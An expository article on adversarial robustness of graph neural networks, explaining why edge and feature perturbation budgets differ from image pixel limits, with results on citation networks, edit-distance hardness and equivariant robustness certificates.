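# Why graph perturbations differ from image perturbations

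## Small changes to images and to graphs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. Research on adversarial examples began with images, where a change counts as slight if a person sees no difference between the original and the altered picture. Since 2018 researchers have also studied adversarial examples for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges. The nodes might be accounts in a social network or papers in a citation index. Models that take graphs as input now help to detect financial fraud, and fraudsters have a motive to tamper with that input. To claim that such a model withstands small changes, one first has to decide which changes to a graph are small, and the test used for images does not carry over.

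### The image case

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image $x$, picked a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the network output $l$ for $x + r$. They found such a change for every network and every image they tried. In one set of examples, the network labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

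Random noise is far less harmful than the changes found by the search. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got about half of them right. With changes found by the search, at roughly a sixteenth of that strength, it got none right. The subject is therefore the worst change of a given size, and the average effect of many changes is a poor guide to it.

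Later work fixed the size in advance. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave each image a set $S$ of allowed changes and trained the model against the worst member of that set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice of $S$ is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which allows all pixel values to change at once, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, sets $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Computers commonly store a colour value as a whole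 number from 0 to 255, so each value may shift by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

This limit makes a sensible test only under three assumptions. One is that people cannot tell two pictures apart when $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is small. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that "visually indistinguishable" is hard to define rigorously. Researchers bound the pixel changes instead, although they know that such distances measure perceived similarity poorly. Still, anyone who doubts a particular case can compare the two pictures side by side.

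Another assumption is that the altered picture still shows the same thing. If it didn't, a model would be right to change its answer. Croce and colleagues therefore rely on limits small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed set. In practice it mostly does. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small test with human volunteers on CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

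A large change to an image can preserve its meaning, too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes attacks on handwritten digits that alter only the background or draw a line over the image. The digit keeps its meaning, but the pixels change so much that a limit loose enough to allow the attack would also allow images of other digits. Being imperceptible and preserving meaning are therefore separate requirements, even if a tight pixel limit usually satisfies both.

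The remaining assumption is that the model classifies each image alone. In the formula above, the maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate $\delta$ for each image, and that choice doesn't affect the loss on any other image. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of such attacks on graphs with node features, explains that under this assumption, an attacker can make a trained model misclassify instance $i$ only by manipulating instance $i$ itself.

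### A citation network as an attributed graph

In an attributed graph, each node has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and a paper's features record which words occur in it. Two matrices represent the network. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $u$, column $v$ if papers $u$ and $v$ share an edge and a 0 otherwise, and each row of the matrix $X$ is one paper's feature vector.

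Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used the citation network Cora, which has 2,708 papers, 5,429 links and 1,433 features per paper. They ignored the direction of the citations. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, and by these figures the average degree in Cora is about four.

Node classification means predicting the class of every node when only some classes are known. Cora's papers fall into seven classes, and Kipf and Welling gave their model the classes of only 20 papers from each, about 5% of the total. Links help because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. For example, a paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. Kipf and Welling caution that linked nodes are not always similar, and their model learns from the data how to use information from a node's neighbours.

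Their model is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes each node's output by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. One layer of it, a graph convolution, is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The rows of $H^{(l)}$ are the nodes' current vectors, starting with $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself, so that it keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds each node's degree plus one. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that the model learns, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear step, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node $v$ of degree $d_v$ the layer amounts to this:

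$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}}\; h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\Big)$$

where $u$ runs over $v$ and its neighbours. In words: take the vectors of the node and its neighbours, scale each one down according to the degrees at both ends of the link, add them up, multiply by the learned weights, and apply the non-linear step. Every node uses the same $W^{(l)}$.

Suppose four papers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are connected by the links $a$–$b$, $b$–$c$ and $c$–$d$, and a two-layer model predicts the topic of $a$. The first layer adds the features of $b$ to the vector at $a$, and those of $c$ to the vector at $b$. The second layer updates $a$ from $b$ again, and the vector at $b$ now contains information from $c$. The features of $d$ reach $c$ in the first layer and $b$ in the second, so they don't affect the prediction for $a$. The part of the graph that can influence a node's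 prediction is called its receptive field. With $K$ layers, it includes the features of all nodes up to $K$ steps away.

Zügner and colleagues drop the non-linear step to make their search for attacks tractable, which reduces the two layers to $\hat{A}\hat{A}XW$. The row of $\hat{A}\hat{A}$ for $a$ then gives the weight of each paper's features in the prediction for $a$. The weights for the four papers, in two versions of the drawing that differ by a single link, are as follows.

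| Graph | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Link $c$–$d$ removed | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Link $a$–$d$ added | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The added link gives $d$, which had no influence, the same weight as $b$. It also raises the weight of $c$, which now reaches $a$ by two routes. Removing $c$–$d$ raises the weight of $c$ too, even though that link touches neither $a$ nor its neighbour $b$, and the features of $d$ never affected $a$. This happens because the removal lowers the degree of $c$, so the formula divides by a smaller number. For this kind of model, the receptive field therefore includes some edges with one end outside it.

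### Perturbation sets, attacks and certificates

The graph counterpart of the set $S$ is the perturbation set $B(X, A)$, which contains every altered graph $(X', A')$ that an analysis allows. Günnemann (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks*, defines it in general form as all graphs within some chosen distance of the original. Most published work sets a budget, which caps the number of changed edges or features. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, also specify which edges an attacker may add or remove, and give every feature its own permitted range.

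An attack is a search through $B(X, A)$ for a graph that does damage, and its effect depends on when the change happens. In an evasion attack the model has finished training and its weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the model learns from the altered data. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, cover both cases with one formula, which in the present notation reads

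$$\max_{(X',A')\in B(X,A)} O\big(f_{\theta^*}(X',A')\big), \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(X^\circ,A^\circ)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model and $O$ measures the damage, for instance the probability of a wrong class at some node. Setting $(X^\circ, A^\circ)$ to the original graph gives evasion, and setting it to the altered graph gives poisoning. Poisoning is the harder computation, since every candidate graph implies a new round of training.

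The distinction between attacks before and after training matters more for citation networks than for photographs. Experiments on Cora are normally transductive: the papers to be classified are already in the training graph, without their labels. Inductive learning deals with nodes that arrive only after training. In the transductive case, Zügner and colleagues consider evasion, which targets an already trained model, unrealistic because whoever runs the model would train it on the tampered graph.

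The same altered graph can also harm a model in a poisoning attack but barely affect it in an evasion attack. Günnemann reports on a 2019 poisoning attack that changed 5% of the edges and lowered models' accuracy by around 6 to 16 percentage points. Models trained on the altered graph did badly even when the researchers put the original graph back. Models trained on the original graph lost hardly any accuracy on the altered one, so a test of evasion alone would have missed the harm.

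A failed attack proves little, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate is a proof that the prediction for a node $v$ stays the same for every graph in the perturbation set:

$$f(X',A')_v = f(X,A)_v \quad \text{for all } (X',A') \in B(X,A)$$

with $f(\cdot)_v$ standing for the class that the model assigns to $v$. The proof covers that set and nothing beyond it, and it concerns constancy: a wrong prediction can have a valid certificate. According to a recent survey, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), certificates that rest on random noise still cover only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets.

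### Where the image assumptions fail

Günnemann names three difficulties that set graphs apart from other kinds of data: the space of possible changes is complex and largely discrete, the data are interdependent, and there is no obvious notion of similarity.

The space of changes to a graph is complex because an attacker can edit features, edges or both, and it is discrete because a citation either exists or does not. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers, so there are about 3.7 million ways to flip one edge and about 6.7 trillion ways to flip two. Image attacks follow the gradient, which gives the effect of an infinitesimal change. On a graph, an attacker who uses the gradient must extrapolate from it to estimate the effect of going from "no edge" to "edge", and Zügner and colleagues warn that this estimate can differ from the true loss.

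Edits to a graph's structure are discrete, which undermines the assumption that a small change preserves meaning. With pixels, one can always shrink $\varepsilon$ until the cat is clearly still a cat, but the smallest structural edit to a graph is one whole edge. Paper $a$ in the drawing has only one link, so two edits, removing $a$–$b$ and adding $a$–$d$, replace its entire neighbourhood. Where features are real numbers, limiting each value to a range works much as it does for pixels, but Zügner and colleagues treat features as zeros and ones, so these are discrete too. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) reports that no earlier work on node classification had explicitly addressed whether a rewired paper still belongs under its old topic.

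Because nodes are interdependent, a graph model does not classify each input alone. An attacker with no access to $a$ can edit $c$ and still shift the prediction for $a$, and the same edit may shift the predictions for $b$ and $d$. Liu and colleagues note that only changes to nodes within $K$ steps can affect a $K$-layer prediction. The 2026 survey's statement that one well-chosen edge can change a prediction "far from where it was made" is therefore an overstatement for evasion against a two-layer model. Under poisoning the distance limit disappears, since all nodes share the learned weights. Poisoning can spread from one image to another for the same reason, so even image predictions are independent only after training. It was not clear beforehand that interdependence would make graph models more fragile. Zügner and colleagues thought a prediction based on many nodes might be steadier than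 one based on a single instance.

The assumption about eyesight fails for graphs because they have no obvious notion of similarity. Cora has thousands of links, and no one can tell from two drawings of it that five have moved. The same graph may also look like a different one when it is laid out differently. The pixel limit for images was a rough proxy for a judgement that people could make themselves, but people cannot make such a judgement about large graphs. Sun and colleagues list several candidate measures of similarity, including the number of neighbours two nodes share, cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity. They found that few researchers had examined any of these in depth for adversarial use.

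## Counting changed edges and attributes

Most studies set budgets by counting differences between the original graph and the perturbed one. With a budget of five edges, the perturbation set contains every graph within five edge changes of the original. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025), which covers attacks on methods for finding communities in a network, still describes such a limit as the measure used in several works. The count is easy to state, but its significance varies by node, because one edge can supply a quarter of one node's input and about a hundredth of another's.

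### The count and its budgets

For a matrix $M$, the L0 count $\|M\|_0$ is the number of entries that are not zero, so $\|A'-A\|_0$ is the number of entries in which two adjacency matrices differ. An undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ occupies two entries, one in row $u$ and one in row $v$, so the count for edges needs a factor of one half. With budgets for edges and attributes, the perturbation set is

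$$B(X,A)=\Big\{(X',A'):\ \tfrac12\|A'-A\|_0\le\Delta,\ \ \|X'-X\|_0\le\Gamma,\ \ \|A'_v-A_v\|_0\le\Delta_v,\ \ \|X'_v-X_v\|_0\le\Gamma_v\ \text{ for all } v\Big\}$$

where $A_v$ and $X_v$ are the rows that belong to node $v$. The global budgets are $\Delta$ for edges and $\Gamma$ for attributes, and $\Delta_v$ and $\Gamma_v$ are the local budgets at node $v$. A new link between $u$ and $v$ uses up one unit of $\Delta$, one of $\Delta_u$ and one of $\Delta_v$. Günnemann writes out the case in which the attributes stay fixed. Many attacks drop the local budgets as well, which leaves only $\Delta$.

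*Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) explicitly includes the factor of one half, and omitting it doubles the apparent budget. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, put 5% of the edges in Cora-ML at 798 changes. Cora-ML is a citation network related to Cora, with 2,810 papers and, by their figure, an average degree of 5.68. That makes about 7,980 edges, 5% of which is 399, so they seem to have counted every edge twice.

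A cap on the largest single change is useful for pixels because every value can change slightly. In an unweighted graph, an entry of $A$ can only switch between 0 and 1, so a cap below 1 forbids all edits and a cap of 1 allows every possible graph. The sum of the absolute differences equals the number of changed entries. The usual ways of measuring a change therefore either reduce to this count or fail to limit the edits usefully.

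Weighted graphs are an exception because an attacker can adjust a link's weight slightly. *IGA-LWP* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict these weights, but its budget still limits how many links the attacker can change.

A further difficulty arises when an attacker may edit both edges and attributes. Zügner and colleagues put both under one budget:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X'_{ui}-X_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}|\le\Delta$$

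In a citation network, this formula counts changing one word the same as changing one citation. But in Cora, an attribute change adds or removes a single word, while a new link brings in a neighbour's whole feature vector. With $\Delta=4$, an attacker could alter four words in one paper's record or cut every link of a paper of average degree. Separate budgets avoid adding the two units, but someone still has to decide how many words to allow for each citation.

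### How much one edge weighs

Even among edges, one change can have a larger effect than another. In a simple model that replaces each node's vector with the average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, a node of degree $d$ averages $d+1$ vectors. If an attacker adds one neighbour, the node averages $d+2$ vectors, and the new one has a weight of $1/(d+2)$, which is smaller for nodes of higher degree.

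| Degree before the attack | Share of one new neighbour | New neighbours needed to supply a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 4 |
| 100 | 1/102 | 34 |

At a node with 100 links, the attacker needs 34 edges for an effect that a single edge achieves at a node with two.

In Kipf and Welling's graph convolution, a link's weight is $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, so it also depends on the degree of the node at the other end. Suppose again that the target had two links. A new neighbour that also had two receives a weight of $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 4}=0.25$, and one that had 100 receives $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 102}\approx 0.05$. Both edits use one unit of the budget, but the first neighbour has about five times the weight of the second.

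The effect of an attribute change also depends on the node's degree, but in the opposite direction. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives the optimal feature attack for a graph convolutional model when the budget limits the total size of the change. The best attack changes each node's features in proportion to $\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the node's degree, so a node of degree 100 receives a change about 5.8 times as large as a node of degree 2. A node's features also flow to its neighbours, so changing them at a well-connected node affects more of the graph, whereas a single new edge has less effect there because the node already has many.

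### What a global budget permits

Researchers often express a global budget as a percentage of the edges. Cora's 5,429 citation links join 5,278 distinct pairs of papers, so a budget of 5% allows 263 changes. If spread evenly, that would be about one change for every ten papers.

A global budget does not require the attacker to spread changes evenly, however. Replacing all the links of a paper that has four takes eight changes (four removals and four additions), so 263 changes are enough to give 32 such papers entirely new neighbourhoods. The attacker could also add 263 links to one paper. The pixel limit for images prevents this kind of concentration because it applies to each pixel separately, much as a local budget applies to each node.

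Gosch and colleagues found that attackers do concentrate their changes on some nodes. When they attacked a graph convolutional network on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes whose predictions they changed had received more edge changes than they originally had edges. *EvA* (2025), which introduces an attack based on evolutionary search, also points out that a node's degree can more than double while the attack stays within its global budget. Attacks on a single chosen node had mostly avoided this problem because researchers kept the number of changes near or below that node's degree. According to Gosch and colleagues, no attack on many nodes at once had enforced such limits.

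### Adding local limits

One reason for the gap is that the search is hard even without local limits. An attacker who may add five edges to a single node in a graph of 2,810 nodes can choose them in about $1.5\times10^{15}$ ways. Checking them all at a million graphs per second would take about 46 years. Attacks on many nodes have far more combinations to search, so they rely on approximate methods.

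Gosch and colleagues built on an existing search called PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent). It represents an attack by a matrix $P$ that has a 1 wherever an entry of $A$ flips:

$$A'=A+(\mathbf{1}-2A)\odot P$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A missing edge with $P_{uv}=1$ becomes $0+1=1$, and an existing one becomes $1-1=0$. During the search, the entries of $P$ may take any value between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use gradients. In each round, PR-BCD works on a random block of possible edges, raises the values that increase the model's loss, and scales the result back to fit the global budget. It then replaces the least useful candidates with new random ones. At the end, it turns the fractions into actual edge changes.

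The new version, LR-BCD, changes the step that enforces the budget. It sorts the candidate changes by value and goes down the list, checking whether each one fits within the global budget and the local budgets of both nodes. Enforcing all these limits exactly would be hard, but the sorted list gives a quick approximation. Because the method handles only a block of candidates at a time, it also runs on large graphs. Gosch and colleagues used it to train a model on a citation network of about 169,000 papers with less than 20 GB of memory. They say an earlier method that considers all pairs of nodes at once would need several terabytes.

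They set each node's local budget at half its degree, rounded down, and at a quarter for the largest network. Under plain averaging, the half-degree limit keeps the share of new neighbours below one third at every node, which evens out much of the difference between nodes of low and high degree. With rounding, a node with one link gets a budget of zero, and a node with two or three links gets a budget of one. Most papers in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so the attacker can change at most one edge at each of these, although changes elsewhere may still affect their predictions.

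The next table gives the percentage accuracy of an ordinary graph convolutional network under the two attacks, at a global budget of 25%. Citeseer and Pubmed are citation networks, and Squirrel is a network of Wikipedia pages. In Squirrel and the synthetic graph, linked nodes often belong to different classes.

| Graph | No attack | Global limit only | Global and local limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 38.0 | 48.5 |
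| Cora | 79.9 | 44.1 | 47.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 |
| Pubmed | 77.4 | 39.3 | 52.8 |
| Squirrel | 42.0 | 6.9 | 15.8 |
| Synthetic graph | 62.0 | 47.1 | 45.1 |

Local limits made the model look considerably more robust on most of these graphs, by 10.5 percentage points on Cora-ML and 13.5 on Pubmed, so some of the damage reported under global budgets depends on attacks that rewire a few nodes heavily. But the model was still fragile, losing 34 points on Cora-ML.

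On the synthetic graph, the attack with only a global limit seems to do two points less damage than the more restricted attack. A perfect search would never give this result, because an attacker with fewer restrictions can always copy the restricted attack. The gap is smaller than the standard errors, which are above four points, and it illustrates how imprecise these searches are.

The choice of budget also affected what models learned when Gosch and colleagues trained them against attacks. Their model learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. On a small social network, the model learned to ignore the edges almost completely when trained against globally limited attacks. Such a model resists any change to the edges, but it no longer benefits from the graph. The model kept using the edges when they trained it against locally limited attacks.

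On Citeseer, the model trained with local limits reached 70.1% under locally limited attack and 60.9% under globally limited attack. The model trained with only a global limit reached 68.5% and 64.3%, respectively. Each model outperformed the other against the type of attack used in its own training, so neither is more robust overall.

Gosch and colleagues call the figure of one half reasonable for all but the largest of their graphs, but they don't derive it from a principle. They argue for limiting changes because making more edits than a node's degree often alters the node's correct class.

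### Degree and attack success in a large benchmark

If one edge has less influence at a well-connected node, attacks with a fixed budget should fail there more often. A large 2026 benchmark offers evidence on this. It covers seven attacks, including a naive random baseline, and eight defences on six graphs. Each attack could make one to five changes per target node, in both evasion and poisoning settings. Of the 453,461 training runs, about 354,500 were for tuning each model, a step that earlier evaluations had often skipped, and the other 99,000 or so measured the attacks.

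Earlier studies mostly chose targets as Zügner and colleagues did: ten nodes that the model classifies with a wide margin, ten with a narrow margin, and twenty at random. This method ignores degree, and most nodes in small citation networks have few links. The benchmark tested high-degree targets separately. On three citation networks, poisoning attacks caused even undefended models to misclassify only 5% to 28% of these nodes. On Pubmed, choosing high-degree targets lowered the success of one-edge attacks on a graph convolutional network by 22.6% on average. Nodes with few links and nodes with narrow margins remained vulnerable.

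The benchmark's conclusion that high-degree nodes are inherently more robust is only partly justified, because five changes are a much smaller share of the neighbourhood at a node with 100 links than at one with three. A fair test of inherent robustness would let the budget grow with degree. Günnemann reports that the first attack by Zügner and colleagues, tested on Cora-ML with a budget equal to the target's degree or half of it, could change the prediction for almost any node. This does not settle the matter for nodes with hundreds of links, but it suggests that much of their apparent robustness comes from the fixed number of changes.

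The harm from one changed edge depends not only on a node's degree but also on how clearly the rest of its neighbourhood supports the prediction. The benchmark also includes Squirrel and a similar network called Chameleon, whose nodes have dozens of links on average. With a budget of one change, undefended models had a higher average misclassification rate on these two graphs (34.0%) than on the citation networks (27.8%), although a single edge is typically a smaller share of a node's links in Squirrel and Chameleon. With five changes, the rate was lower on these two graphs (46.9%) than on the citation networks (52.2%). Linked nodes in Squirrel and Chameleon often differ in class, so a well-connected node there may have neighbours that give conflicting evidence, and one more can change the prediction.

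### Costs, access and new nodes

A plain count treats all edges as equally easy to change. A fraudster can link two accounts of their own in seconds, but getting a stranger to accept a link takes more effort. One can represent this by giving each possible edge a cost $c_{uv}$ and limiting the total:

$$\sum_{u<v}c_{uv}\,|A'_{uv}-A_{uv}|\le C$$

If every change has a cost of 1, the total cost is the number of changes. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) compares equal costs, which it says previous attacks used, with two schemes in which costs differ between edges. It also limits changes to 20 per node by default. This limit doesn't depend on degree, so an attacker can replace all the edges of a node that has only a few. One simple attack in the paper tries to make a fraudulent node look legitimate. If the node has fewer than 20 links to other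 fraudulent nodes, the attack deletes them all and uses the remaining changes to add links to legitimate nodes.

Restricting which nodes an attacker can access takes less detail than assigning costs, which must be known or guessed. Zügner and colleagues name a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to have at least one end in that set and every changed attribute to belong to a node in it. When the target is outside the set, they call this an influencer attack, since the attacker can reach the target only through other nodes. For example, a fraudster might use a few hijacked accounts to affect how another account is classified.

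*IGA-LWP* applies a similar restriction to link weights. Its local attacker can alter only links attached to one end of the target link, much as a customer of an online shop controls only their own purchases. Some researchers count nodes instead of edges. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) gives its attacker between one and six influencer nodes, and attacks succeeded more often as the number rose. A node budget suits sensors because taking over a device may be harder than falsifying its readings afterwards. Comparing it with an edge budget requires converting between nodes and edges, and the conversion will differ from case to case.

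Injecting new nodes is a different kind of change. Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, argue that in social and citation networks an attacker usually cannot alter existing relationships but can create fake accounts or entries. With $n$ original nodes and $k$ injected ones, the new adjacency matrix is

$$A'=\begin{pmatrix}A & A_{\text{new}}\\ A_{\text{new}}^{\top} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The block $A$ is the original graph, unchanged. The $n\times k$ matrix $A_{\text{new}}$ records links between old and new nodes, and the zero block means the new nodes have no links to each other. Since $A'$ has more rows and columns than $A$, the difference $A'-A$ is undefined, and the L0 count no longer applies directly. We can count the new edges by first adding $k$ isolated nodes to the original graph, but that count leaves out the number of fake nodes and the content of their features, so an injection budget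 has to limit these separately.

Injected nodes can do harm even when they carry no information of their own. Kohli and Sikdar give them all-zero feature vectors by default. In a simplified two-layer model, an injected node collects the features of its real neighbours in the first layer and passes them on to all of those neighbours in the second, so it connects real nodes that may have been unrelated. A fake account with ten links adds only ten edges but creates two-step paths between 45 pairs of real accounts.

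### The case for counting

Despite these problems, counts are easy to compute from two lists of edges, and the same definition works for a citation network and a network of bank accounts. A count also corresponds to something an attacker might have to do, such as buy that many fake links. Increasing the budget only adds graphs to the set of allowed graphs, so a model's worst-case accuracy cannot rise.

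A shared definition makes results easier to compare only if researchers also agree on the details. In the experiments of Gosch and colleagues, a 25% budget means 25% of half the summed degrees of the nodes under attack. Their test set contained a tenth of all nodes, so on Cora-ML the budget comes to about 200 changes, or 2.5% of the edges in the whole graph, if the test papers have an average number of links. In another study, 25% might mean ten times as many changes. The 2026 benchmark found that the tuning of the attacked model also affects results. For one pairing of attack and model, tuning shifted the misclassification rate by about 15% on average under the same budgets.

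Counting edits also makes robustness easier to prove, because the set of graphs within a given number of edits is finite and has a simple structure. A certificate can sometimes cover the whole set. Gosch and colleagues used an existing method to compute certificates on Citeseer, with separate limits for added and deleted edges and a small allowance for statistical error. For an ordinary graph convolutional network, only 1.7% of predictions were both correct and provably unchanged after any three additions, and 4.8% after any five deletions. For one of the models they trained against attacks, both figures were 70.7%.

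Other measures of distance are harder to work with. The graph edit distance, for example, counts the edits between two graphs after matching their nodes as well as possible. Günnemann notes that even computing this distance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. An attack would have to compute it for a great many candidate graphs, and he gives this difficulty as the reason researchers have mainly relied on budgets.

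## Distances that ignore how nodes are numbered

The adjacency matrix $A$ of a citation network lists the papers in an arbitrary order. Sorting them by title instead of by date rearranges the rows and columns of $A$ but doesn't change any citations. A count of changed entries compares two matrices position by position, so the count can be large even when the graph is the same. One remedy is to renumber the nodes of one graph to match the other as closely as possible before counting.

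### Renumbering and the edit distance

Take the path 1–2–3–4 and swap the names of nodes 1 and 2. The links are now 2–1, 1–3 and 3–4, and the two matrices are

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The link 2–3 has disappeared and 1–3 has appeared, so the edge count is two. Yet both matrices describe a path of four nodes.

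A permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and each column, expresses a renumbering, and $PAP^\top$ is the adjacency matrix in the new order. Two graphs are isomorphic if some renumbering turns one into the other. The graph edit distance is the smallest number of edges that one must add or remove to make a graph isomorphic to the other. For graphs with equally many nodes, Grohe (2024), in *Some Thoughts on Graph Similarity*, also writes it as a minimum over all renumberings:

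$$d_{\text{ed}}(A,A')=\tfrac12\min_P\|A-PA'P^\top\|_0$$

The path and its renumbered copy are at distance 0. The path and a star, in which one node links to the other three, are at distance 2, because one link has to move.

In an attributed graph, the features must move with the nodes, so the comparison is between $(X,A)$ and $(PX',PA'P^\top)$. In the earlier citation network $a$–$b$–$c$–$d$, two edits replaced the link $a$–$b$ with $a$–$d$, giving the path $b$–$c$–$d$–$a$. Without features, the edit distance is zero, even though paper $a$'s only neighbour has changed. If the attacker can't alter features and every paper's features are unique, only the original numbering lines the features up, and the edit distance equals the plain count of edge changes. Minimising over renumberings therefore makes the most difference when many nodes look alike.

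### Why the edit distance is hard to compute

Four nodes have 24 possible orders. For Cora's 2,708 papers, the number of orders has more than 8,000 digits. The problem could still be easy if some method avoided checking every order, but a comparison with a famous hard problem suggests that no such method exists.

The Hamiltonian path problem is to decide whether a graph $H$ with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges contains a route along its edges that visits every node exactly once. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems with no known fast method. We can compare $H$ with a simple path of $n$ nodes, which has $n-1$ edges. If $H$ contains the route, we can lay the path along it and delete the other $m-n+1$ edges of $H$. If it doesn't, at least one edge of the path falls where $H$ has none, and the edit distance is at least $m-n+3$. So the edit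 distance is at most $m-n+1$ exactly when the route exists, and a fast test of whether the distance is within this bound would solve the Hamiltonian path problem.

Bülte, Mayer and Müller (2026), in *A Separator-based Algorithm for the Graph Edit Distance Problem*, cite this link to Hamiltonian paths and report that even approximating the distance is difficult. A fast method that was always within some fixed factor of the true distance would return zero exactly when two graphs are isomorphic. It could therefore be used to test for isomorphism, and no polynomial-time method for doing that is known.

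Computing the distance remains hard even for simple graphs. *Graph Similarity and Approximate Isomorphism* (2018) proves this for two trees, and Limmer and Kriege (2026), in *On the Complexity of Graph Edit Distance in Restricted Graph Classes*, prove it for two paths with labeled edges. Gervens and Grohe (2022), in *Graph Similarity Based on Matrix Norms*, study a local version that replaces the total number of edits with the largest number at any one node, much like a local budget. They prove hardness even for trees in which every node has few links. In practice, according to Bülte and colleagues, the best exact solvers handle graphs of about 50 to 100 nodes.

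### Renumbering the output with the input

The list of predicted classes also follows the node numbering. Suppose the correct classes on the path are biology for node 1 and physics for the rest. After the swap, the biology paper is node 2, so the correct list is physics, biology, physics, physics. This differs from the old list in two positions, although no paper has changed its topic, so a model that kept its output constant would be wrong about two papers.

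A task is equivariant if renumbering the input renumbers the correct output in the same way. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define robustness for such tasks, which also include predicting the forces on the atoms of a rotating molecule. They start from any ordinary distance, such as the edge count, and look for a new distance that is the same for every renumbering of the altered graph and never exceeds the original. A distance that is always zero would meet both conditions, so they also require the new distance to be the largest that does. They prove that the only such distance is the minimum of the original distance over all renumberings, which for the edge count is the edit distance.

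Their definition of robustness, written for graphs, is

$$\max_{(X',A')\in B(X,A)}\ \max_P\ d_{\text{out}}\Big(f(X,A),\ P^\top f(PX',PA'P^\top)\Big)\le\delta$$

Here $B(X,A)$ is an ordinary perturbation set and $d_{\text{out}}$ counts the nodes whose predicted class differs. The steps are to edit the graph within the budget, renumber it, run the model, undo the renumbering on the output with $P^\top$, and compare the result with the original predictions. If $\delta=0$, no node may change class under any combination of edit and renumbering.

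### Reusing ordinary certificates

Checking every renumbering would be hopeless, but a model with the same symmetry as the task makes it unnecessary. If $f$ is equivariant, then $f(PX',PA'P^\top)=P\,f(X',A')$, and so

$$P^\top f(PX',PA'P^\top)=P^\top P\,f(X',A')=f(X',A')$$

Because the renumbering cancels, Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that an equivariant model meets their definition if and only if it is robust in the ordinary sense on $B(X,A)$. A certificate for up to five changed edges is therefore already a certificate for edit distance five, and obtaining it doesn't require computing an edit distance.

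Kipf and Welling's graph convolution has the required symmetry. Renumbering the nodes replaces $\hat A$ with $P\hat AP^\top$ and $H$ with $PH$, so a layer returns $\sigma(P\hat AP^\top PHW)=P\,\sigma(\hat AHW)$, which is the old output in the new order. The symmetry holds because every node uses the same weights and the sum over neighbours doesn't depend on their order.

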